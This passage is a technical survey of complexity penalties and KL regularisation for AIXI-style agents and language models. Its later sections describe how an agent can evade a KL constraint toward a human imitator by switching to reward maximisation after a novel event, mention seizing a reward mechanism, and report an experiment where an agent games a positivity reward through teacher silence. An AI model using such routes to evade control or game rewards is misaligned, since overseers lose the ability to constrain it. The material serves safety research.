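lives, however large N is. These terms add up to a finite total, because the weights 2^(−K) do. The leverage penalty doesn't contradict de Blanc's theorems, because probabilities that shrink as fast as 1/N have no computable lower bound of the kind that the theorems require. The factor 2^(−K) is still necessary. Without it, every possible promise would count for about one life, and there are infinitely many possible promises.

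Critics object that the leverage penalty can leave a person unable to be convinced by any evidence they could gather. *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* considers a case where the stranger offers to do a googolplex's worth of good (a googolplex is 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰). A person who assigns the offer a probability of one in a googolplex would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to believe it, far more than anyone could take in during a lifetime. They would still disbelieve the stranger even if the sky split open on command. They would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that people today could affect a googolplex future lives.

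One answer is that the person's actions would still respond to the evidence. If the sky splits open, and that is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the expected number of lives saved rises by a factor of a billion, whatever N is. The person might then pay while still almost certain that the stranger is lying, which Yudkowsky found suspicious.

Another objection is that the argument for the factor 1/N assumes the agent could have been any of the N people affected. An agent that wants to make paperclips could not have been one of the paperclips, so it would still be vulnerable to a mugger who offers 3↑↑↑↑3 of them.

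A reply in the discussion *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* allows unbounded utility as long as extreme outcomes are improbable enough for the expectation to exist. By de Blanc's theorems, the universal prior cannot meet this condition if the utility is computable and depends only on percepts. Bounded utility avoids the problem without changing any probabilities. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the threat can lower expected utility by at most about 10⁻³⁰¹, so even the tiny loss of utility from paying five dollars is enough reason to refuse. The drawback is that beyond some number of lives, saving more of them hardly matters to the agent.

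### Finding the best plan or policy

Even when a best plan exists, no program can find it in every case. Suppose a program could always find the best plan in a deterministic world that the agent knows completely, as in Stefansson and Johansson's experiments. We could give every plan a very low reward except a plan x and a plan of the same length made up only of zeros, then raise the reward for x until the program's output switched to x. The reward at that point would show how much more complex x is than the plan of zeros. The program would therefore let us find strings whose complexity is above any chosen number, which the argument based on Berry's paradox rules out.

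The best plan is limit-computable, though. For each of the finitely many plans of a given length, the agent can calculate the reward and approximate the plan's complexity from above. After finitely many corrections every estimate is exact, and from then on the agent has the best plan but cannot tell that it does.

The agent doesn't need to know K to penalise a policy's complexity. It can search through programs p and compare V(p) − λℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is the length of p. If two programs produce the same policy, the shorter one scores higher, so the best program is the shortest description of its policy. Computing V remains difficult because some programs never return an action after certain histories, and some hypotheses in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts. No program can identify all such cases in advance.

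Wyeth and Hutter show how to approximate V from below despite these gaps. Where a hypothesis makes no further predictions, they assume the worst possible continuation. If the utility is continuous, never negative and can be approximated from below, then the value of each policy can also be approximated from below, even for policies that sometimes fail to answer. They note that, without a penalty, such policies are never better than ones that always answer. A complexity penalty could change this, because a program that answers only when it matters may be shorter.

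The agent can then search for a nearly optimal policy by running all programs in parallel and raising its estimates of their scores. It keeps one program as its current choice and switches only when another program's estimate is at least 0.01 higher. Suppose λ is 0.005 and the first choice is a 10-bit program, which scores at least −0.05. Estimates never fall and no score can exceed 1, so the agent switches at most 105 times. After the last switch, its choice scores within 0.01 of the best possible, though again the agent cannot tell that the last switch has happened.

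### How far AIXI is from computable

Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable, but Leike and Hutter found that this is true only of a modified version. One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly the same value. AIXI could take either, but a procedure that estimates their values ever more closely may keep switching between them. Accepting any action whose value is within some small ε of the best removes this obstacle.

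The other obstacle comes from the original definition of value for an agent with an infinite future, which ignores rewards in histories that end. Suppose one action earns 1, after which the environment stops, while another earns 0.01 and then nothing, but the environment continues forever. The original definition favours the second action. Leike and Hutter replace it with one that counts every reward the agent receives, which also makes the value easier to approximate. Their upper bounds for agents with an infinite future are:

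| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | limit-computable | computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | one level higher | limit-computable |
| AIXI as originally defined | two levels higher | one level higher |

"One level higher" means that a procedure can approach the answer only if it can consult a device that solves the halting problem, and each further level requires a more powerful device. On at least some universal machines, the original AIXI requires more than limit computation, even within ε. The restriction to ε is minor, because ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) gives a limit-computable version of the more exploratory agent from the previous section.

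For some machines, a policy close to AIXI's value can be computed only in the limit. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which any policy that stays within 1/9 of AIXI's value after every history could be used to solve the halting problem. The machine gives a large weight to an environment in which a certain observation presents the agent with a choice that depends on whether program n halts. One action then earns ½ per cycle forever. The other earns 1 per cycle if program n halts, and if it doesn't, the environment eventually stops. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so a policy within 1/9 of the best has to choose correctly for every n.

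An agent with a complexity penalty always follows a finite program, and no finite program can answer all of these questions correctly. So on that machine, the agent must fall more than 1/9 short of AIXI after some histories, however small λ is.

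## How is a complexity penalty related to KL regularisation?

A complexity penalty is a special case of KL regularisation. A KL-regularised agent samples its policy from a distribution q and receives a penalty of λ times the KL divergence of q from a default distribution p₀. If p₀ favours simple policies in the same way that AIXI's prior favours simple environments, and the agent commits to a single policy π, the penalty equals λK(π) plus a constant.

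The KL divergence measures the departure:

D(q‖p₀) = Σₓ q(x) ln [q(x)/p₀(x)]

The KL divergence of q from p₀ is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. If the default gives two options probability one half each and the agent always takes the first, the divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit.

### The free-energy objective

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat this divergence as the cost of making a decision. Their example is an antelope that has to choose a direction in which to flee from a predator. If it considered every possible route, the predator would probably have eaten it before it finished. It starts with some default probability p₀ of running in each direction, and deliberation turns these probabilities into q. The decision maker chooses q to maximise

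Σₓ q(x)U(x) − (1/β) · D(q‖p₀)

Physicists call this kind of expression a free energy. The parameter β represents the decision maker's resources, and a larger β reduces the penalty for deliberation.

Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm in the divergence from axioms much like those they used to link utility to information in their earlier paper. Narrowing eight equally likely directions to one incurs three times the penalty of narrowing them to four. The axioms again don't determine the conversion rate, which here is 1/β.

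The best distribution multiplies each default probability by an exponential of the utility:

p*(x) = p₀(x) · e^(βU(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · e^(βU(x)) over all options. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides, solve for U(x), and substitute the result into the objective. The terms in p₀ cancel, which leaves

(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) · D(q‖p*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second term is zero if q = p* and positive otherwise, so p* is the best choice.

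At β = 0 the decision maker follows the default, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to pick the option with the highest utility. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) compares the decision makers between these extremes to points on a rate–distortion curve, since each gets the most utility possible for the amount of information it processes.

### From KL divergence to description length

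Now let the options be whole policies and replace U with V(π). For the default, take

p₀(π) = 2^(−K(π)) / C

where C is the sum of 2^(−K(π)) over all computable policies, which is at most 1.

An agent that commits to one policy π gives it probability 1, so its divergence from the default is

ln [1/p₀(π)] = K(π) · ln 2 + ln C

Its score is therefore

V(π) − (ln 2/β) · K(π) − (ln C)/β

The last term is the same for every policy, so the agent picks the policy that maximises V(π) − λK(π), with λ = (ln 2)/β.

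An agent that can randomise between policies need not choose only the one with the highest V − λK. Suppose it has two policies, one of 10 bits with a value of 0.5 and one of 14 bits with a value of 0.9. The default gives the shorter policy 16 times the probability of the longer one. At β = 6.93, λ is 0.1, and both policies have a V − λK of −0.5. The factor e^(βV) is 32 for the shorter policy and 512 for the longer one. Since 16 × 32 = 1 × 512, the agent follows each policy half the time.

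| β | λ | Chance of the 10-bit policy | Chance of the 14-bit policy | Policy with the higher V − λK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 94% | 6% | – |
| 3.47 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% | 10-bit |
| 6.93 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 13.86 | 0.05 | 6% | 94% | 14-bit |

A committed agent switches policies abruptly at λ = 0.1, while the other agent shifts gradually. The two policies tie at that point, and tossing a fair coin to choose between them scores higher than following either one. The divergence in bits equals the average complexity of the policies the agent might follow, minus the entropy of its choice, plus a constant. Entropy measures the randomness of the choice in bits, and each bit adds λ to the agent's score. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, so it scores 0.1 more than either policy alone.

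The number of policies also matters if the agent randomises. Suppose one 10-bit policy and 1,024 different 20-bit policies all have the same value. An agent that maximises V − λK always uses the 10-bit policy. But the 20-bit policies together have the same weight as the 10-bit policy, so the randomising agent uses a 20-bit policy half the time.

An agent that randomises still rarely chooses the compromise policies that a complexity penalty excludes. In the earlier example of policies A, B and C, no λ made the agent choose B. At λ = 0.05, the randomising agent would choose A and C 48.5 per cent of the time each, and B only 3 per cent.

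The preference for simplicity comes entirely from the default. If the default gave 1,024 policies equal probability, committing to any one of them would incur the same 10-bit penalty, so the penalty would not favour the simplest. A default can also represent habits, or the behaviour of someone the designer trusts. However, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty towards a model that imitates a trusted policy cannot reliably control an advanced agent.

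### Reward as evidence

The best distribution p* has the form of a Bayesian update, with p₀ as the prior and e^(βV) in place of the probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation. With the simplicity default,

log₂ p*(π) = V(π)/λ − K(π) + constant

Each λ of value therefore counts as one bit of evidence. In the example with λ = 0.1, the longer policy's extra 0.4 in value counts as four bits, which cancel its four extra bits of length. AIXI trades evidence against length in the same way when it weighs hypotheses about its environment, but its evidence consists of percepts it has received.

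This approach is known as planning as inference. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply it to language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text. They then train it further to produce text that earns a high reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model π₀. The best distribution over texts x is proportional to

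π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward. (This β multiplies the penalty, so it is the inverse of Ortega and Braun's.)

Without the penalty, the best model would always produce the single text with the highest reward, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because of the penalty, and that reward maximisation is the wrong way to think about it. As evidence, they cite a method that minimises a different divergence and gets comparable results, though it is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They also value separating the choice of distribution from the choice of how to sample from it. A developer could train the model towards the chosen distribution, or leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable outputs.

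*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) later applied the same identity to agents whose inner workings the developer cannot access, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it to analyse how language models learn to reason. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian reading offers little guidance on choosing training settings and doesn't yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

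### What the inference reading assumes

Planning as inference usually introduces an imaginary yes-or-no observation, "this policy is optimal", and assumes that the probability of a "yes" grows exponentially with the policy's value. Korbak and colleagues note that other assumptions are possible. For example, to stop a model from swearing, a developer could give every text with a swear word a probability of zero and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

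The exponential also makes the overall scale of rewards meaningful. If we multiply all rewards by 10 and leave β unchanged, the longer policy in the example gains 40 bits of evidence instead of 4. Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, accepts this consequence and interprets a large difference in reward as a strong preference. The overall scale has no such meaning in ordinary expected utility theory.

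When outcomes are random, the agent's behaviour depends on whether it averages rewards before or after taking the exponential. Suppose a safe action earns 0.5 for certain, and a risky one earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Their expected rewards are equal, so an agent that averages first takes each action half the time. If it takes the exponential first, with β = 10, the safe action gets a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and the risky one gets the average of e¹⁰ and 1, or about 11,000, so the agent takes the risky action about 99 per cent of the time. Tolpin points out that many versions of planning as inference take the exponential first, which makes them sensitive to risk. Only the version that averages first matches V − λK.

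The result also depends on whether the agent randomises once over whole policies or again at every step. In an example of Tolpin's, one action ends the game with a reward of 1. The other earns nothing and is equally likely to end the game or return the agent to the start. With β = 1 and equal prior weights, inference over whole policies gives the rewarding action a probability of 0.73. A common alternative, which adds a bonus for the entropy of the agent's choice at each step, lowers this to 0.55 because returning to the start lets the agent collect another bonus. A penalty on K(π) corresponds to inference over whole policies, since K(π) measures the complexity of the whole policy.

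### Searching for simple programs that earn reward

Correa, Griffiths and Daw (2024), in *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning*, come close to using V − λK directly. They search for short programs that play simple games of chance, and score each program π by

βV(π) + ln p(π)

The prior p(π) is the probability that a random process choosing from a fixed set of basic operations would write the program π. Programs with more parts or larger constants are less likely, so −ln p(π) serves as a description length in a fixed code.

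In one game, the player has 20 turns on two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Correa and colleagues searched for the strategies with the highest value at each level of complexity. One of the simple ones is "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action that paid out and otherwise switches. A longer and much more effective program keeps a running tally of the evidence for each machine. The search also found a program that counts wins, ignores losses and chooses partly at random. It does slightly better than win-stay, lose-shift and resembles the behaviour of rodents that learn only from rewards.

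The prior can also explain why people explore at random. In an experiment by other researchers, people chose more randomly when they had six choices left than when they had one, although the best strategy involves no randomness. In Correa and colleagues' model, a program that adds up past rewards chooses less randomly as its totals grow. A large constant in the program would make its choices less random from the start, but the prior makes large constants improbable. The best constant is larger when only one choice remains, because reducing randomness is worth more then.

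Correa and colleagues contrast their method with penalties that measure how far the agent's action probabilities are from uniform. Those penalties ignore the structure of the program that produces the actions. Their own penalty, however, doesn't count the resources needed to run the program, such as memory.

### Minimum description length control

In multitask learning, an agent can learn its default from experience. Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Minimum Description Length Control*, train an agent on a series of related tasks with two policies. The control policy π chooses the actions, and a simpler default policy π₀ summarises what worked in earlier tasks. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, write the objective as

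E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) is the description length of the default, and L(π|π₀) is the extra length needed to describe the control policy once the default is known. The KL divergence between the two policies measures this extra length. If they are identical, the extra length is zero and the agent simply pays for the description length of its policy.

In practice, both policies are neural networks, and the method adds noise to the default network's weights during training instead of estimating Kolmogorov complexity. A weight that tolerates a lot of noise carries little information, so the penalty on L(π₀) favours a default network that relies on as few precise weights as possible.

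One test used a grid of four rooms. The goal was in one of two rooms for the first 20,000 episodes and in one of the other two for the next 20,000. The default policy learned to ignore the goal and head for the nearest door, which remained useful when the goals moved. The agent adapted faster than one with an unpenalised default, which had overfitted to the old goals. It also adapted faster when the signal that had marked the rewarded location began to mark the unrewarded one.

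An unpenalised default can prevent an agent from learning a later task. For example, an agent with an unpenalised default never learned to swing a pole upright when its previous task had only required it to keep the pole balanced.

Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues also prove that over N tasks, the default policy's average shortfall against the best fixed distribution over defaults shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The proof assumes that the tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the default always gives the optimal action at least some minimum probability. A better default improves their bound on how long the agent needs to learn a new task. This supports simplicity as a way to learn faster across related tasks, but it doesn't address whether an agent should give up reward in a single task for a simpler policy.

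The 2023 paper uses the same method to model habit and deliberate control. In the Stroop test, people see colour words printed in various colours, and find it hard to name the colour of the print when it conflicts with the word. In the simulation, the default policy learned to read the word and ignore the instructions. The divergence between the two policies was highest when the agent had to name a conflicting colour, which is also when both people and the agent respond most slowly.

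### Penalising mutual information

The agents that Wu and Sims trained use their own average behaviour as the default. Each agent keeps a running record p(a) of how often it takes each action, and for taking action a at position s it pays

β[ln π(a|s) − ln p(a)]

Averaged over the agent's positions and actions, this is the mutual information between the two.

Wu and Sims use the divergence at each position to predict how long a decision should take. The predicted decisions are slow next to holes and cliffs, where the agent has to depart from its usual behaviour, and fast elsewhere. They have not fitted these predictions to human reaction times.

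They also trained agents in 20 versions of each world, with 100 episodes in each. Agents with a low penalty lost more reward just after each change than agents with a high penalty, but earned more by the end of the 100 episodes. Some high-penalty agents even improved across a change, though this was partly because they learned so slowly that they had not finished learning the previous version.

Mutual information is a Shannon measure, so it depends on probabilities, whereas K depends on the length of programs. Suppose an agent visits 64 squares equally often, and moves right on half of them and up on the other half. The mutual information between square and action is one bit, whichever squares are in each half. If the agent moves right on the left side of the grid and up on the right side, a very short program describes the policy. If someone picked at random the 32 squares where the agent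 moves right, describing the policy typically takes about 60 bits.

The two measures also respond differently when the agent's circumstances change. If the agent began to spend 99 per cent of its time on squares where it moves right, the mutual information would fall to 0.08 bits, but the policy's Kolmogorov complexity would stay the same.

Shannon and algorithmic measures of information agree on average. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that if objects come from a known distribution and the machine has a table of the probabilities, their average complexity equals the entropy of the distribution, up to a constant. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives the corresponding result for mutual information, whose algorithmic version is roughly the number of bits that knowing one object saves in describing another. But these results are about averages over many objects,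 while the penalty λK(π) applies to the particular policy the agent follows.

### Self-AIXI and its regularised version

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that puts prior weights on policies as well as environments. Self-AIXI predicts its own actions using a weighted mixture of policies, ζ. It updates the policies' weights after each action, as AIXI updates the weights of its hypotheses after each percept. It chooses the action that would have the highest value if it behaved as ζ predicts from then on, so it doesn't have to search through all its possible future actions as AIXI does.

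Catt and colleagues recommend a simplicity-based prior for environments and suggest the same for policies. A weight of 2^(−K(π)) in this mixture affects only what the agent expects itself to do, and the agent's own actions can override it, so it is not a complexity penalty. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if the mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy and a further technical condition holds. They conjecture that this condition does hold. In experiments with practical approximations, Self-AIXI beat AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

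Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, add a KL term to Self-AIXI. Their agent picks the action a that maximises

Q(a) − λ ln [π*(a)/ζ(a)]

where Q(a) is Self-AIXI's estimate of the action's value and π* is the optimal policy. They relate the term to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future, and argue that universal agents therefore seek control over their environment for its own sake as well as for reward. They also argue that the agent still approaches AIXI's performance, but they report no experiments.

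This KL term compares the mixture with the optimal policy, however complex that policy is, so it has no connection with simplicity. Its effect also depends on the sign of λ, which Hayashi and Takahashi give as positive in one place and negative in another. Suppose the optimal policy takes an action with probability 0.9 and the mixture gives it only 0.3. The logarithm of their ratio is about 1.1, so a positive λ lowers the action's score and pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. A negative λ pushes the agent towards it, but the agent would already have to know the optimal policy to calculate the term.

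## Does a complexity penalty hold back a reward maximiser?

A complexity penalty on the policy does little to hold back a reward maximiser, because "find the policy with the highest value and follow it" is a short program. Behaviour that stops short of the maximum for good reasons, as a careful person's does, may take far more bits to describe. The maximiser's simplicity also weakens a KL penalty if the default policy is a model that imitates people.

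### How long an optimal policy has to be

Suppose an agent knows its environment μ and has a lifetime of m cycles. A program can contain descriptions of μ, m and the utility function U, simulate every possible course of action, and take the actions that lead to the highest expected utility. The simplest optimal policy π* is no longer than this program, so

K(π*) ≤ K(μ) + K(U) + K(m) + c

where c is the length of the search instructions. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proved this for deterministic environments whose description includes the reward rule, so that K(U) is part of K(μ). The same bound holds for the simplest optimal plan.

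Suppose the four terms are 3,000, 50, 20 and 500 bits, for a total of 3,570, and π* has a value of 1. The agent would prefer a 100-bit policy with a value of 0.5 only if λ were above about 0.00014. A policy that behaves like a careful human assistant might take ten million bits, because it has to encode a great deal of human knowledge and habit. At λ = 0.0001, the penalty is about 0.36 for the maximiser and 1,000 for the assistant. The penalty would therefore rule out the assistant at a much smaller λ than it would need to deter the maximiser.

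The bound is only an upper limit, and an optimal policy can be much simpler than its environment. In Hernández-Orallo's example, the environment outputs an incompressible stream of observations and rewards the agent for copying each one. The environment and the agent's actions are both very complex, but the policy "copy the last observation" is short. A policy that learns from its percepts may not need to describe μ or the reward rule either. A large K(U) therefore holds the agent back only if the agent has to know the goal in advance.

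The bound holds only if a program can carry out the search. No program can do this for AIXI's mixture of environments, because AIXI's policy is incomputable.

### Reward and complexity in cellular automata

Hernández-Orallo also measured how reward varies with policy complexity, to judge how difficult an environment is. The environments were elementary cellular automata. Each is a ring of 21 cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. The agent occupies one cell and sees that cell and its two neighbours. At each step it can move to a neighbouring cell and can change the value of the cell it is on. Its reward increases with the number of 1s nearby.

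The policies were 1,900 random programs, each up to 20 instructions long, in a language with six instructions. Each ran for 300 steps from the same starting state. Hernández-Orallo estimated their complexity by removing redundant instructions and compressing the rest. The table gives the results for four update rules, with the estimates converted to bits.

| Rule | Average reward | Highest reward | Bits in the simplest policy with the highest reward |
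|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 16 |
| 110 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 8 |
| 122 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 16 |
| 164 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 28 |

Hernández-Orallo estimates that a full description of one of these environments would take at least a few thousand bits, so the bound is far too loose to be useful here. Under rule 184, the penalty would have to exceed 0.037 per bit before an agent preferred an empty program that earned the average reward to the best policy in the sample.

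Complex policies earned hardly more reward than simple ones on average, and the correlation between complexity and reward was between 0.03 and 0.17. But the rewards of complex policies varied more, so the best policy in a sample was sometimes fairly complex. In a second experiment, each policy started from the state the previous one had left. When Hernández-Orallo increased the sample from 1,900 to 9,500 policies, the highest reward under rule 110 rose from 0.74 to 0.81, and the complexity of the simplest policy that earned it rose from about 18 bits to 39. A complexity penalty could prevent gains like this one while still letting an agent earn most of the reward.

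The figures are low partly because the language's instructions already suit the task. The highest reward in a random sample may also be lower than the true maximum.

### Charging for computing time

The program behind the bound is short but may take an extremely long time to run. Hernández-Orallo gives chess as an example. Its rules are simple and unlimited computation would reveal the best move, but finding that move in practice is very hard. The bound can fail if the measure of complexity also counts running time.

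The best-known measure of this kind is Kt, which the computer scientist Leonid Levin introduced. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, applies it to policies:

LS(π, μ) = L(π) + log₂ S(π, μ)

Here L is the length of the policy's program and S is the average number of computing steps it uses in environment μ. The logarithm comes from measuring the effort of finding the policy by trial and error. A search that tries programs in order of length must try about 2^L of them, and if it runs each for S steps, it takes about 2^L · S steps in total. The logarithm of this total is L + log₂ S, so doubling the running time adds as much as one extra bit of program length.

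In one of Hernández-Orallo's tasks, the agent sees two panels of dots and must choose the one with fewer. A simple program picks n random points in each panel and chooses the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It is right 57.5 per cent of the time with one point, 74.6 per cent with 10, 85.0 per cent with 50 and 86.8 per cent with 100. The four versions have almost the same length, so an agent with a penalty on K would use 100 points. If running time is proportional to n, an agent with a penalty of 0.02 per bit of Kt would use 50, because doubling n to 100 adds one bit, which increases the penalty by 0.02 but accuracy by only 0.018.

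Kt is also computable, unlike K. Only finitely many programs can have a Kt below a given limit, and each has a maximum running time, so another program can check them all.

However, because of the logarithm, Kt penalises long searches very little. By a common estimate, chess has 10¹²⁰ possible games. A program that examined them all could never finish in our universe, but its running time adds only about 400 bits to its Kt. At λ = 0.0001, that is a penalty of 0.04. A penalty proportional to the running time itself would rule this search out even at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per step.

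Neither kind of time penalty holds back a maximiser that has an efficient algorithm. In Stefansson and Johansson's 60-by-60 room, trying all sequences of 118 moves would add at least 274 bits to Kt, but dynamic programming finds a plan with the highest reward in about 425,000 calculations, which add 19 bits. A time penalty therefore restrains the agent when good solutions are hard to compute, whether or not those solutions are dangerous.

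### A KL penalty towards an imitator

Developers of language models commonly use a KL penalty to stop a model from exploiting flaws in its reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model without enough restraint may start to produce nonsensical text. Cohen and colleagues show that a penalty for departing from a model of human text can fail even if the people who wrote the text would never do anything dangerous.

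In their setting, trusted people choose the first k actions. A Bayesian imitator ξ then predicts what they would do next, using every computable hypothesis about them, weighted by the universal prior. An agent takes over and maximises a utility between 0 and 1, subject to a limit on how far its actions may diverge from ξ over its whole lifetime. Cohen and colleagues assume that the utility function is flawed and that near-maximal utility is therefore dangerous. For example, an agent might get the most reward by seizing control of the mechanism that delivers it. The limit is meant to prevent this.

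One difficulty is that KL divergence depends on direction. Suppose the people would never press a certain button, but the imitator presses it with a probability of 1 per cent. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so the imitator is good by the usual standard. An agent that also presses the button 1 per cent of the time has no divergence from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

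Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows how much an agent can gain from this. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, after history h. Let v be any value below the highest that the agent could still achieve. Then some policy π has a value above v and a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of less than

K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

The terms have the following meanings:

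- K(E) is the length of a program that checks whether E has happened.
- K(U) is the length of the utility function, which is very short if the agent just adds up its rewards.
- K(v · ξ(h)) is the complexity of a number that tells the search when to stop. The search can only approximate values from below, and it has to scale them by ξ(h), the probability that the mixture gives to the history. A value of v slightly further from the maximum may make this number simpler.
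- The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

Nothing in the bound depends on how the people behaved, and the amount of training data k does not appear in it either.

To prove the theorem, Cohen and colleagues take each hypothesis about the people and construct a second one: "they behave like this until E happens, and then they maximise U". If Δ is the sum of the four terms, the second hypothesis is at most Δ bits longer than the first, so it has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is therefore on hypotheses that predict maximising behaviour. This means the divergence of a maximising policy from the imitator is at most Δ bits.

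If Δ is 100, the imitator assigns a probability of perhaps 10⁻³⁰ to switching to reward maximisation, so it would practically never switch on its own. But an agent can choose to switch, and the total divergence is at most 100 bits however long it goes on maximising, because the imitator learns to predict more maximising once the agent has switched. With a penalty of 0.001 per bit instead of a limit, the agent would lose at most 0.1 in utility.

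### How soon something simple and new happens

Imitating people uses none of the agent's limit, so it can imitate them until E happens and then start to maximise. More training data helps only by including more of the simple events, so that the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this effect is extremely weak. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

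The proof uses the event "step T has arrived", which is new at step T and about as complex as the number T. However much time has passed, there are always larger numbers with very short descriptions. The simplest of these may be far beyond the agent's lifetime, but other simple ones come sooner. After a billion steps, the next power of two is 2³⁰, only 7 per cent further on. After a billion billion steps, it is 2⁶⁰. The exponent 60 takes only about one more bit to write than 30, so a billion times as much data makes this kind of event about one bit more complex.

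The theorem concerns ideal Bayesian imitation, which no real system carries out, and its constants are unknown. It also doesn't show that a sufficiently tight limit would fail. A limit of 20 nats, for example, is about 29 bits, which is too few to encode a tree search and Bayes' rule on any ordinary machine.

Other measures of distance may do worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues also consider total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under a limit on this distance, only optimal actions become more likely, even if the default is the trusted policy itself. A finite KL divergence from the trusted policy at least guarantees that the agent never does anything the people would never do.

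### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the default policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on another model's rating of how positive the reply sounded. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune, because the agent ignored a low penalty once it found a strategy that earned high reward, and it learned nothing under a high one. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

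The agents learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student usually said nothing back, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral began to predict more silence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent make something about 22,000 times as likely as it was. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent's behaviour diverged more from that of the people who wrote the training text than from that of the model that imitates them.

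They also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of conversations:

| Pair | Teacher judged better | Teacher judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and the 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral and the 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Lower divergence per token therefore did not make behaviour more normal, and they advise developers to look at the total divergence.

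The experiment supports the claim that an agent can, with little penalty, push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would not show. But silence is simple whatever the reward, and it just happened to score well here, so the experiment does not test whether policies with near-maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them.

*ARMOR* (2026) describes a related weakness of KL penalties. In its experiments, a language model was trained on mathematics until just before its performance began to fall, then trained further with a penalty on its KL divergence from that best version. A heavier penalty greatly reduced this divergence, but the best version's divergence from the model fell much more slowly. An agent can therefore stay close to its default by one measure while dropping much of what the default would do.

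### Pessimism as an alternative

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of the most probable hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. Suppose one hypothesis gives "comply" a probability of 0.9 and "override" 0.1, while another gives them 1 and 0. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.9 and 0, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.1.

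If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the people to take any given action. An agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it does from the people, so any limit on its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the people. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

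The set has to be large enough to contain the true hypothesis. To guarantee this with probability 1 − δ, its cut-off α must be below δ times that hypothesis's prior weight. If an accurate description of the people takes a million bits, α must be below 2^(−1,000,000), so the set will also include an enormous number of rival hypotheses. The chance that the agent asks for help tends to zero, but this may take a very long time. Nobody yet knows how to approximate the method efficiently, and Cohen and colleagues concede that the method could limit what a superhuman agent achieves.

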